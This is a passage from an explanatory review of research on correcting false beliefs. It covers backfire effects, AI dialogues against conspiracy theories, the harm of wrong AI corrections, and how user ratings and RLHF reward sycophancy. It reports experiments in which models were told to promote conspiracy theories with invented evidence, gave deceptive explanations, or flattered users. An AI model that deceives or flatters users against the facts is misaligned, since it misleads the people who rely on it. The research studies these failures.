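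The first Iraq result also rests on 33 conservatives. The 95% interval around the 32-point gap runs from roughly zero to 65 points, although an analysis of all 130 students gave stronger evidence that the correction's effect depended on ideology. The wording of the 2005 correction may have contributed too. It mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical weapons, which a sympathetic reader could have taken as support for the statement that he had hidden or destroyed them. The 2006 version left this out, and Nyhan and Reifler consider the simpler wording one possible explanation for the reversal. They also suggest that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, and that conservatives had come to see Iraq as less important.

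### Looking for the effect again

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) reports the largest attempt to find the effect. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, Wood and Porter corrected claims on 52 polarised issues where they expected backfire. No correction strengthened the false belief. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

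An earlier draft had found one exception. Poynter (2016) reports that, of the 36 topics the researchers had tested by then, only the correction about weapons in Iraq backfired, and that they then tried a simpler wording. The backfire seems to have been specific to that claim or to the wording of the correction.

Some backfire effects found in vaccine studies have also failed to replicate. Nyhan and Reifler found one among people who worried about vaccines' side effects, but Haglin found none using the same methods and questions. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to replicate a different study's backfire effects. Its researchers asked several questions about each outcome before the correction, straight afterwards and a week later.

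### How noisy answers can imitate backfire

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the studies that had looked for the effect and concluded that it is not robust. Researchers had found it almost entirely in subgroups, such as politically interested Republicans, and the subgroup differed between studies. Studies that look at many subgroups will find some apparent effects by chance.

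Backfire was also much more common when researchers measured a belief with a single question (37%) than with several (8%). A single answer is noisy, because people may misread the question or choose a number almost arbitrarily. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) later tested this directly in *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability* and found that backfire was associated with unreliable questions.

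Regression to the mean can produce the same illusion in studies that ask people twice. If people rate a claim two times with nothing in between, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.4, someone whose first rating was 2 standard deviations below average will, on average, give a second rating only 0.8 below it (0.4 × 2). If this person reads a correction in between, the rating will still go up unless the correction lowers it by more than 1.2 standard deviations. If the question is more reliable and the ratings correlate at 0.85, the rise without a correction is only 0.3.

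When people rate a belief twice, regression to the mean can look like backfire. A control group makes this visible because its ratings rise too. The public debunking website had no control group, so the 17% of visitors who became more certain of their theory are not evidence of backfire. Regression to the mean can't explain the Iraq result, however, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once. The likelier weaknesses of that result are its reliance on a single question and the small number of conservatives.

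Swire-Thompson and colleagues found little evidence that repeating a false claim to refute it backfires by making the claim more familiar, when a clear correction accompanies the claim. Several studies found that repeating the claim just before correcting it helped. An assistant can therefore repeat the user's false claim when correcting it, which also makes the correction easier to recognise.

### When the facts change but the opinion stays

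Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, writes that journalists exaggerated the 2010 findings and that corrections typically make beliefs somewhat more accurate. Yet false political beliefs can last for decades. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

He thinks one reason is that corrections rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Another reason is that a correction's effect fades while politicians keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its previous level.

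An assistant could reach people better than a fact-checking website because it can respond when a user brings up a false claim. But it can't influence what the user hears afterward.

A correction may have a lasting effect on a factual belief without changing an attitude, which is how favourably someone sees a policy, a person or a group. Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter found that correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. But someone who learns that crime has fallen can credit their own party, doubt the figures or want more police anyway. Nyhan notes that opinions sometimes follow the facts and sometimes do not. Experiments that strengthened people's belief in climate change, for instance, also found more support for action.

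A correction can succeed without changing a person's attitude. People who want more police may have reasons that never depended on the crime rate, so one statistic is unlikely to change their minds. Votes are even further removed from any single fact because they depend on many opinions at once. If an assistant's purpose is to correct an error, the right test is whether the user now has the fact right.

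### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

The study that ADL supported measured both a belief and the attitude connected to it. ADL, the Anti-Defamation League, is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The researchers, who included Costello, Pennycook and Rand, recruited 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Each person described the belief and the evidence for it, then went into one of three randomly assigned groups:

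- The debunking group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against it and to focus on facts instead of scolding.
- The control group discussed the pros and cons of working from home with the same model.
- The warning group had the control conversation, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message gave no counter-arguments.

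Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and how favourably they saw Jews and other groups. The table shows how the debunking group's ratings differed from those of the other two participant groups, with 95% intervals.

| | Compared with control | Compared with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | −13.1 (−15.7 to −10.5) | −9.3 (−12.1 to −6.4) |
| Favourability towards Jews, everyone | +1.0 (−0.6 to 2.5) | +0.5 (−1.0 to 1.9) |
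| Favourability towards Jews, people who began below 50 | +7.3 (3.5 to 11.2) | +6.1 (2.1 to 10.0) |

The fall in belief is similar to the one for established conspiracy theories in the 2024 study. By subtraction, the warning, which simply told people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the control conversation. On average it did not strengthen the belief, though such a blunt statement seems likely to provoke defiance. The warning also made the purpose of the study obvious and still had much less effect than the arguments did, which helps to rule out the possibility that people changed their ratings to please the researchers.

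People gave widely varying reasons for believing the same theory. 112 participants discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population. Of the claims they made in support of it, 60% came from only one person each. A standard rebuttal would have missed many of these claims.

The dialogue didn't detectably improve attitudes towards Jews overall, but attitudes did improve among the 266 participants, about a fifth, who began with an unfavourable view. Their 7.3-point rise was about 25% of their starting level, so they must have begun at around 29 and finished at around 37, still on the unfavourable side. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether the effect depended on people's initial attitude, so this result is more credible than a subgroup effect found by searching the data. But with only 266 people across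 three groups, it needs replication.

About five weeks later, 896 participants rated their belief again. In the debunking group, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. The control group's ratings fell in the meantime, which narrowed the gap. The researchers estimate that 49% of the immediate change in belief persisted, and 53% of the change in attitude among people who had started with an unfavourable view. A simpler comparison of the randomly assigned groups still found a significant effect on belief but not on these people's attitudes. The study is a preprint, and the durability of the attitude change is its least certain result.

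### Beliefs that people care about or share

If identity protects beliefs from correction, an AI should have the least success correcting beliefs central to a person's outlook. The dialogue was somewhat less effective for people with the strongest overall belief in the antisemitic theories, and for those who saw Jews least favourably.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants beforehand how important their conspiracy theory was to their understanding of the world. In the first experiment, when the AI could use evidence, belief fell by 8.0 points among the 320 people who called the theory very or extremely important. In the second experiment, a control group had an unrelated chat. Compared with that chat, the dialogue lowered belief by 9.8 points more among people who rated their theory this important and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. That difference could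 be chance (p = 0.11), but the 2024 study also found a relatively small effect, 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important. Importance probably weakens a correction, perhaps by a third, but these people still moved towards the evidence on average.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants whether friends and family had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation, compared with about 13 points for all participants. Across the full range of answers, the link between more agreement and a smaller effect was not statistically clear. The dialogue evidently works on people whose friends and family share their belief, though possibly much less well than on others.

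Belief fell 4.5 points less among Republicans than among Democrats, though this could again be chance. Having already heard many counter-arguments made no detectable difference, but people who had found those arguments weak changed their minds less. They may have been harder to persuade, or may have heard only poor arguments.

### Vaccines, the economy and elections

AI dialogues have also reduced false beliefs on subjects closer to party politics, including COVID-19, fraud in the 2020 election and economics. In the economics experiment, telling people that ChatGPT favoured their political opponents weakened the correction. Party loyalty may therefore make people resist corrections partly by changing whom they trust, as well as by making them reject the evidence.

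Costello and colleagues cite research by Lin and others finding that AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from making factual claims. Facts can apparently move political preferences when a canvasser picks the ones that help one side. But a correction supplies whichever fact the user has wrong, and that fact may have little to do with the vote.

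### What private surveys leave out

These experiments may underestimate how much people resist correction in everyday life, because the most committed believers may not volunteer for online studies. However, participants in the *Just the Facts* experiments signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out.

Participants also answered in private. Giving up a claim in an anonymous survey has no social consequences, but doing so in front of friends who believe it may look disloyal. Costello and colleagues point to the 7.3-point fall among people whose friends and relatives most shared their belief as an answer to the strongest version of this worry. This is only a partial answer, because those friends and relatives were not watching and could not reply. Afterwards, participants went back to the same friends and news sources.

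Surveys could also make corrections look more or less effective than they are, because some people give the answer that supports their side whether or not they believe it. A correction will seem to have changed a person's mind if they were exaggerating a belief and then stop, and a successful correction will go unrecorded if they keep exaggerating. Nyhan reviews studies that paid participants for correct answers and usually found smaller gaps between the parties, although payment made only a modest difference on the most prominent disputes.

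An experiment could test the effect of an audience by telling some participants that people who share their belief will read the conversation, and telling others that nobody will. Everyone would then rate the belief once in front of the audience and once in private. If the public ratings stayed high while the private ones fell, the participants would have accepted the correction but been unwilling to admit it. If both stayed high, the audience would have weakened the correction itself.

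## What happens when the AI's correction is wrong?

People often accept a wrong correction, especially when they were already unsure and can't check the answer. In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, the beliefs the AI disputed were nearly all false, but an ordinary assistant may also dispute true ones. Suppose our student's textbook correctly says that the number of sunspots peaks about every 11 years, and the assistant tells her it's every 22. It has confused the sunspot cycle with the time the Sun's magnetic field takes to return to its original direction, which is about 22 years.

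The assistant in this example is trying to give her the right answer. Most experiments test an AI that researchers have instructed to mislead people, which lets them compare a false case with a true one on the same question. Honest mistakes could be less persuasive than deliberate falsehoods, because an AI told to mislead can invent evidence and hold its position when the user objects, while an honest one may contradict itself or give the right answer when asked again. But they could also be more persuasive, because they probably occur most on obscure points that users can't check, and they often come from an assistant that has been right before.

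### An AI that argues for a conspiracy theory

The most detailed evidence on AI that deliberately misleads people comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the preprint mentioned earlier. In four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In all but the third study, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

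| Model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
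| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, the AI was on average about as good at spreading a false belief as at reducing one. But in the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left its arguments against theories about as effective as before. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief 64% as much as the standard model, because it could pick true facts that looked suspicious and leave out their context. A correction can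 therefore be wrong even when every statement in it is accurate.

GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The contrast with the other three recent models suggests that a developer's choices largely determine whether a model will mislead people on request.

The false arguments changed what people believed more than what they were willing to post. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it. After they heard the case for it, the share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, though this could be chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

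### Undoing the damage

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the AI argue for a theory read a notice that it had probably given them false information. They then talked to GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the AI argued for it, and finished at 10%.

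The conditions for this repair were nearly ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a model with access to the first AI's exact claims, and people had just learned that the first AI might have deceived them. People get no such warning when an assistant misinforms them by mistake. The researchers also did not check whether people went back to the false arguments weeks later, as the warehouse fire experiments suggest they might.

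Some damage may have remained even right after the correction. In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level, compared with 5.8 for those who heard the false case and then its correction. The two conversations differed in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

An AI's wrong verdict is more convincing when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements before and after reading an AI's verdict on each. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. Wrong verdicts with explanations changed people's beliefs more than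 wrong verdicts without them, and more than honest explanations did. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily harder to mislead.

Explanations were less credible when their facts did not support the verdict. Suppose the assistant tells our student that sunspots must peak every 22 years because the Sun's magnetic field takes 22 years to return to its original direction. The fact about the field is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. She could spot this by asking what the field's direction has to do with the number of spots, but she might not think to ask, since the true fact makes the whole explanation sound well informed.

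One of the paper's examples appears to have its labels reversed. It lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. One mislabelled item among 28 trivia statements would hardly matter, but if there were others, some of the apparent effect of deceptive explanations on trivia would come from explanations that were correct.

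### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, an AI should be better at correcting a mistake than at creating one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with an AI that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer to each.

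In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, some participants had a conversation with the AI and others saw only a hint that called one answer correct without giving a reason. The table covers the first four questions, for participants who initially disagreed with the AI and never learned whether it was right. The left column therefore shows how often the AI's correction worked when it was accurate, and the right column shows how often it worked when it was wrong.

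| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

True answers had a 33-point advantage over false ones in conversation and none in the hints. A conversation gives people reasons they can test against what they know, and gives the AI a chance to expose its own mistake. Across the experiments, the AI abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of conversations when that answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. A sourdough starter that doubles every day, for example, reaches half its ten-day size on day nine. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day five, it abandoned that answer more than half the time.

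A one-line correction in a list of search terms is less likely than a conversation to change the student's mind, but it also gives her less information for judging whether it is wrong.

The advantage also depends on how sure people are, according to an exploratory analysis that pooled suitable conversations from all four experiments. Among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 50% confident, the advantage was about 1 point. People who began with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were, but the AI was still predicted to talk 60% of them out of it at 90% confidence, compared with 82% at 50% confidence. People probably consult assistants most about things they are unsure of, so the truth will often have little advantage in those conversations.

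More persuasive advisers may further reduce the advantage of arguing for the truth. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. GPT-5 never abandoned an assigned answer in 702 conversations.

### When people learn that the AI was wrong

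Users could protect themselves by trusting an assistant less once it has made mistakes, but only if they find out about them. The third experiment ended with a question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants gave up their right answer after a conversation.

| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
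|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people became much warier of the AI that had been wrong. They gave up a right answer most often when the AI that had been right every time until then made a mistake, so its good record made that mistake more harmful. Without feedback, the difference between the two AIs could be due to chance.

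Even when people noticed that an AI was unreliable, they didn't know why. In the first experiment, where participants learned the answers, those who had talked to the AI that was always wrong gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for how likely it was to have made errors, and 5.9 for how likely it was to have been instructed to mislead them. If users can't tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones, experiments on deceptive AI may be a better guide to how people receive honest mistakes than the difference in motive suggests, though a deceptive AI may argue differently from a mistaken one.

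### Mistakes made in good faith

Two studies used an AI that nobody had instructed to mislead. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each got four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5, and then estimated again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Each person got three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had answered incorrectly.

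People moved about half as far towards the AI's wrong answers as towards its right ones. The shifts were 0.80 and 1.51 in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Someone who began 50% confident in the AI's answer would become about 69% confident if it was wrong and 82% if it was right.

Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. In another 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer when talking with the participant, even though its direct answer had been wrong. Unintentional mistakes can change like this from one attempt to the next, which makes them easier to catch but also makes wrong answers seem less persuasive than they are. A model that makes the same mistake every time would give people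 fewer clues that it is wrong.

After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, up from 55% but below the AI's 75%. In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's written answers and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A student who checks the 22-year figure may likewise search for "22-year solar cycle" and find accurate pages about the magnetic field that seem to support it.

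*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an Indiana University experiment on ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 political headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but called four of the 20 true ones false. Some of the 2,159 American participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would share it.

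Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's were 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false. They were also 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about, perhaps because they took its uncertainty as a sign that the story could be true. The first figure is based on four headlines and the second on two, so other headlines might give different results.

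Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The estimated change was −4.5 points (interval −10.0 to +0.9). Fact-checks written by people improved this ability by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's did little to increase that belief because they confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

### How often must a correction be right?

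Whether an assistant's corrections help on average depends on how often they are right and how much right and wrong corrections change people's beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right correction makes a belief 12 points more accurate and a wrong one makes it 8 points less accurate. If a share p of the corrections are right, the average change is 12p − 8(1 − p), or 20p − 8. This is positive, and correcting people is better than saying nothing, only if more than 40% of the corrections are right.

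Corrections break even when the share that are right equals the harm from a wrong correction divided by the sum of that harm and the gain from a right one. The same calculation works with the measured effects.

| Source of the numbers | Right correction | Wrong correction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 12 points | 8 points | 40% |
| Conspiracy theories, standard GPT-4o | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 48% |
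| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 29% |
| Reasoning questions, conversation | 81% switched | 48% switched | 37% |
| Reasoning questions, bare hint | 25% switched | 32% switched | 56% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, honest GPT-3.5 | 1.51 log-odds | 0.80 log-odds | 35% |

Only the last row concerns honest mistakes, and it includes conversations in which the person already agreed with the AI. The people in the conspiracy rows were undecided, so those rows don't show how easily an AI could talk someone out of a firm, accurate belief.

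The break-even share is a low standard. In the invented example, if 41% of corrections are right, people gain an average of 0.2 points, but the assistant misinforms 59 of every 100 people it corrects. The calculation also weights lost and gained points equally, which is wrong if the mistake concerns a dose of medicine. If each lost point counts five times as much as a gained one, the break-even share rises to 77% (40/52).

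The accuracy that matters is that of the corrections, which can be much lower than the assistant's general accuracy. In the earlier invented example of a model prompted with "Wait a minute", 100 of every 1,000 requests contained a false premise. The phrase raised the number of right corrections from 65 to 85 and the number of wrong ones from 45 to 90. The share that were right fell from 59% to 49%, still above the 40% needed to break even. But only 20 of the 65 extra corrections were right (31%), so on the invented effects the phrase reduced the total gain from 420 points (65 × 12 − 45 × 8) to 300 (85 × 12 − 90 × 8). A developer deciding whether to make an assistant correct people more often should look at the accuracy of the extra corrections, not the average across all corrections.

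The gain from right corrections also needs measuring. When ChatGPT called a headline false, it was right 18 times out of 22, or 82%, far above any break-even share in the table. But DeVerna and colleagues found that people's belief in the false headlines it labelled correctly did not fall significantly. If right corrections barely change what people believe, even a few wrong ones can outweigh them.

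### Warning people about AI

Developers could also warn users that an assistant may be wrong or biased. A preprint by Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice of this kind with 3,208 Americans. The notice said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, sometimes make honest mistakes, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. Participants then discussed a political topic with an AI that argued against their position, or in a randomly chosen direction if they had no strong view.

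The warning cut the AI's effect on people's attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). That was only 1.8 points out of 100 in the first study and about 3 in the second, because the conversations hadn't moved people very far. Telling people which way the AI would argue did not detectably strengthen the warning's effect. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be chance.

Milder warnings seem to have less effect. Jones and colleagues told all participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but many still gave up right answers. The participants in the GPT-3.5 study knew that the AI made mistakes, and they still moved towards its wrong answers. The notice about political persuasion may have worked better because it gave people a reason to suspect the AI's motives. If so, it would be less useful against honest mistakes.

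A warning can also weaken accurate corrections. In the economics experiment described earlier, a message that ChatGPT was politically biased made its accurate corrections 28% less effective. Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes, on which both sides usually have reasonable arguments, and left the effect of warnings on accurate AI to future work.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the assistant is. With the same invented effects, if 90% of its corrections are right, the average gain is 10 points. A warning that halves the effect of every correction reduces the gain to 5 points. An ideal warning, which halved the effect of only the wrong corrections, would raise the gain by just 0.4 points. Warnings that weaken every correction help only when the assistant's corrections do more harm than good.

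A mostly reliable assistant helps more by saying which corrections are doubtful. If it is less sure than usual about the 22-year figure, it can tell the student so and suggest that she look up a graph of yearly sunspot counts, where the gap between peaks is easy to see. This works only if the assistant is less sure of its wrong corrections than of its right ones.

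## Why do user ratings penalise correction?

User ratings penalise correction because people tend to like replies that agree with them, and they usually rate a reply before they can know whether its disagreement helped them. Developers use these ratings in training, so a mild dislike of being contradicted can make an assistant less likely to contradict people.

### Four versions of one model

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares four personas, created by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. The objective persona had to judge users' claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave it new evidence or a good reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona had to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic one had to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

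The researchers first tested the personas on general-knowledge questions, then on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Next, 200 people each talked to one persona about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the persona on five-point scales. Another 198 people wrote two emails, asked a persona for feedback and revised their drafts.

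| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions that changed an opinion | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
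| Improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The objective persona did best under pressure but got the lowest ratings, and people trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. They didn't dislike it, since its average for respect was 3.66 out of 5, but a developer choosing between the four by approval would have dropped the most reliable one. Neither sycophantic persona got significantly better ratings than the baseline. The baseline was already agreeable, accepting the user's framing of a personal situation in 50% of responses, compared with 20% for the objective persona.

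Participants discussed policies on which reasonable people differ, so they never saw a persona stick to a correct answer. Their ratings therefore show how people react to disagreement, which is only part of how they react to a factual correction. The instructions changed the persona's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so some of the lost respect may be reactance to its phrasing.

Although approval differed between personas, opinions changed about equally often with each one, and the final emails were of similar quality. However, the emails were fairly easy to write and a language model graded them, so the study could have missed a benefit from franker feedback. People became less confident in their opinions after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline. That difference is less certain than the gaps in approval, and it might be a good result,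 because someone who has just heard a strong counter-argument has reason to be less sure.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Disagreement may be harder to accept when it concerns the user's own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns.

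People rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more, and in two of the experiments they said they were 13% more likely to use it again. After the live conversations, people the AI had supported were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

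Some of the lower ratings may have been fair. In the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so the AI presumably blamed some people who had done nothing wrong. The first two experiments avoid this problem if the forum's verdicts were sound.

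The experiments also had no neutral AI, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Without one, they can't show whether participants were rewarding support or punishing criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, a challenging one that questioned users' views, and a neutral one whose replies went through a second step that removed any validating language. All three had the same instructions about tone.

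In one study, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly to each of three AIs without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record these reasons, so a developer could easily take it as a sign that the advice was good.

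Since the instructions on tone were identical, the preference probably came from how each AI treated people's views. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that varied warmth separately from agreement, Cheng and colleagues found that warmer wording made no significant difference to quality ratings. Softening a correction may therefore not win back all the approval that the correction loses.

People's preference for the sycophantic AI persisted with longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,364 people either talk to one of the three AIs about personal matters in 12 sessions over three weeks or use no AI. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, where automatic support could do harm. Throughout, people found the sycophantic AI more helpful and more understanding than the other two, and their sense that it understood them grew. By the end, users of the sycophantic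 AI were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers commonly use people's judgements in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three stages:

1. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices.
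3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

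Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers to students who believe the sunspot cycle lasts a hundred years. In each pair, one answer agrees with the claim and the other corrects it, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time (an invented figure), the reward model can reproduce this only by scoring that answer higher. Rearranging the formula gives a gap of the natural logarithm of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 0.2 points, in favour of agreeing with a false claim.

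*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the effect of such a gap in the third stage. Idealised training multiplies the assistant's odds of giving an answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose the assistant agreed with the false claim 30% of the time before this training.

| Strength of training (β) | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Share of answers that agree |
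|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |

The raters' preference never changed, but the assistant went from correcting most students to agreeing with most of them. Using the reward model simply to choose among drafts has a similar effect. If the assistant writes four drafts, each with a 30% chance of agreeing with the student, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, the assistant will agree 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). The size of the gap in scores makes no difference, as long as agreement scores higher.

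The same calculation can also favour correction. Shapira and colleagues show that the result depends on the average log-odds across pairs, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative (about −0.04), and the reward model favours correction. Raters who know the subject and firmly reject false answers could therefore do a lot to make the model favour correction, even if they see only a small part of the data.

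### Do raters really favour agreement?

There is evidence that user ratings penalise correction. Sharma and others (2023) found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues report that this held even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

A shared preference of this kind is hard to detect because developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree, and raters who lean the same way will pass. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from common working conditions.

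Reward models do not always favour agreement, however. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on only about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, its replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more or less likely to correct people, depending on the question.

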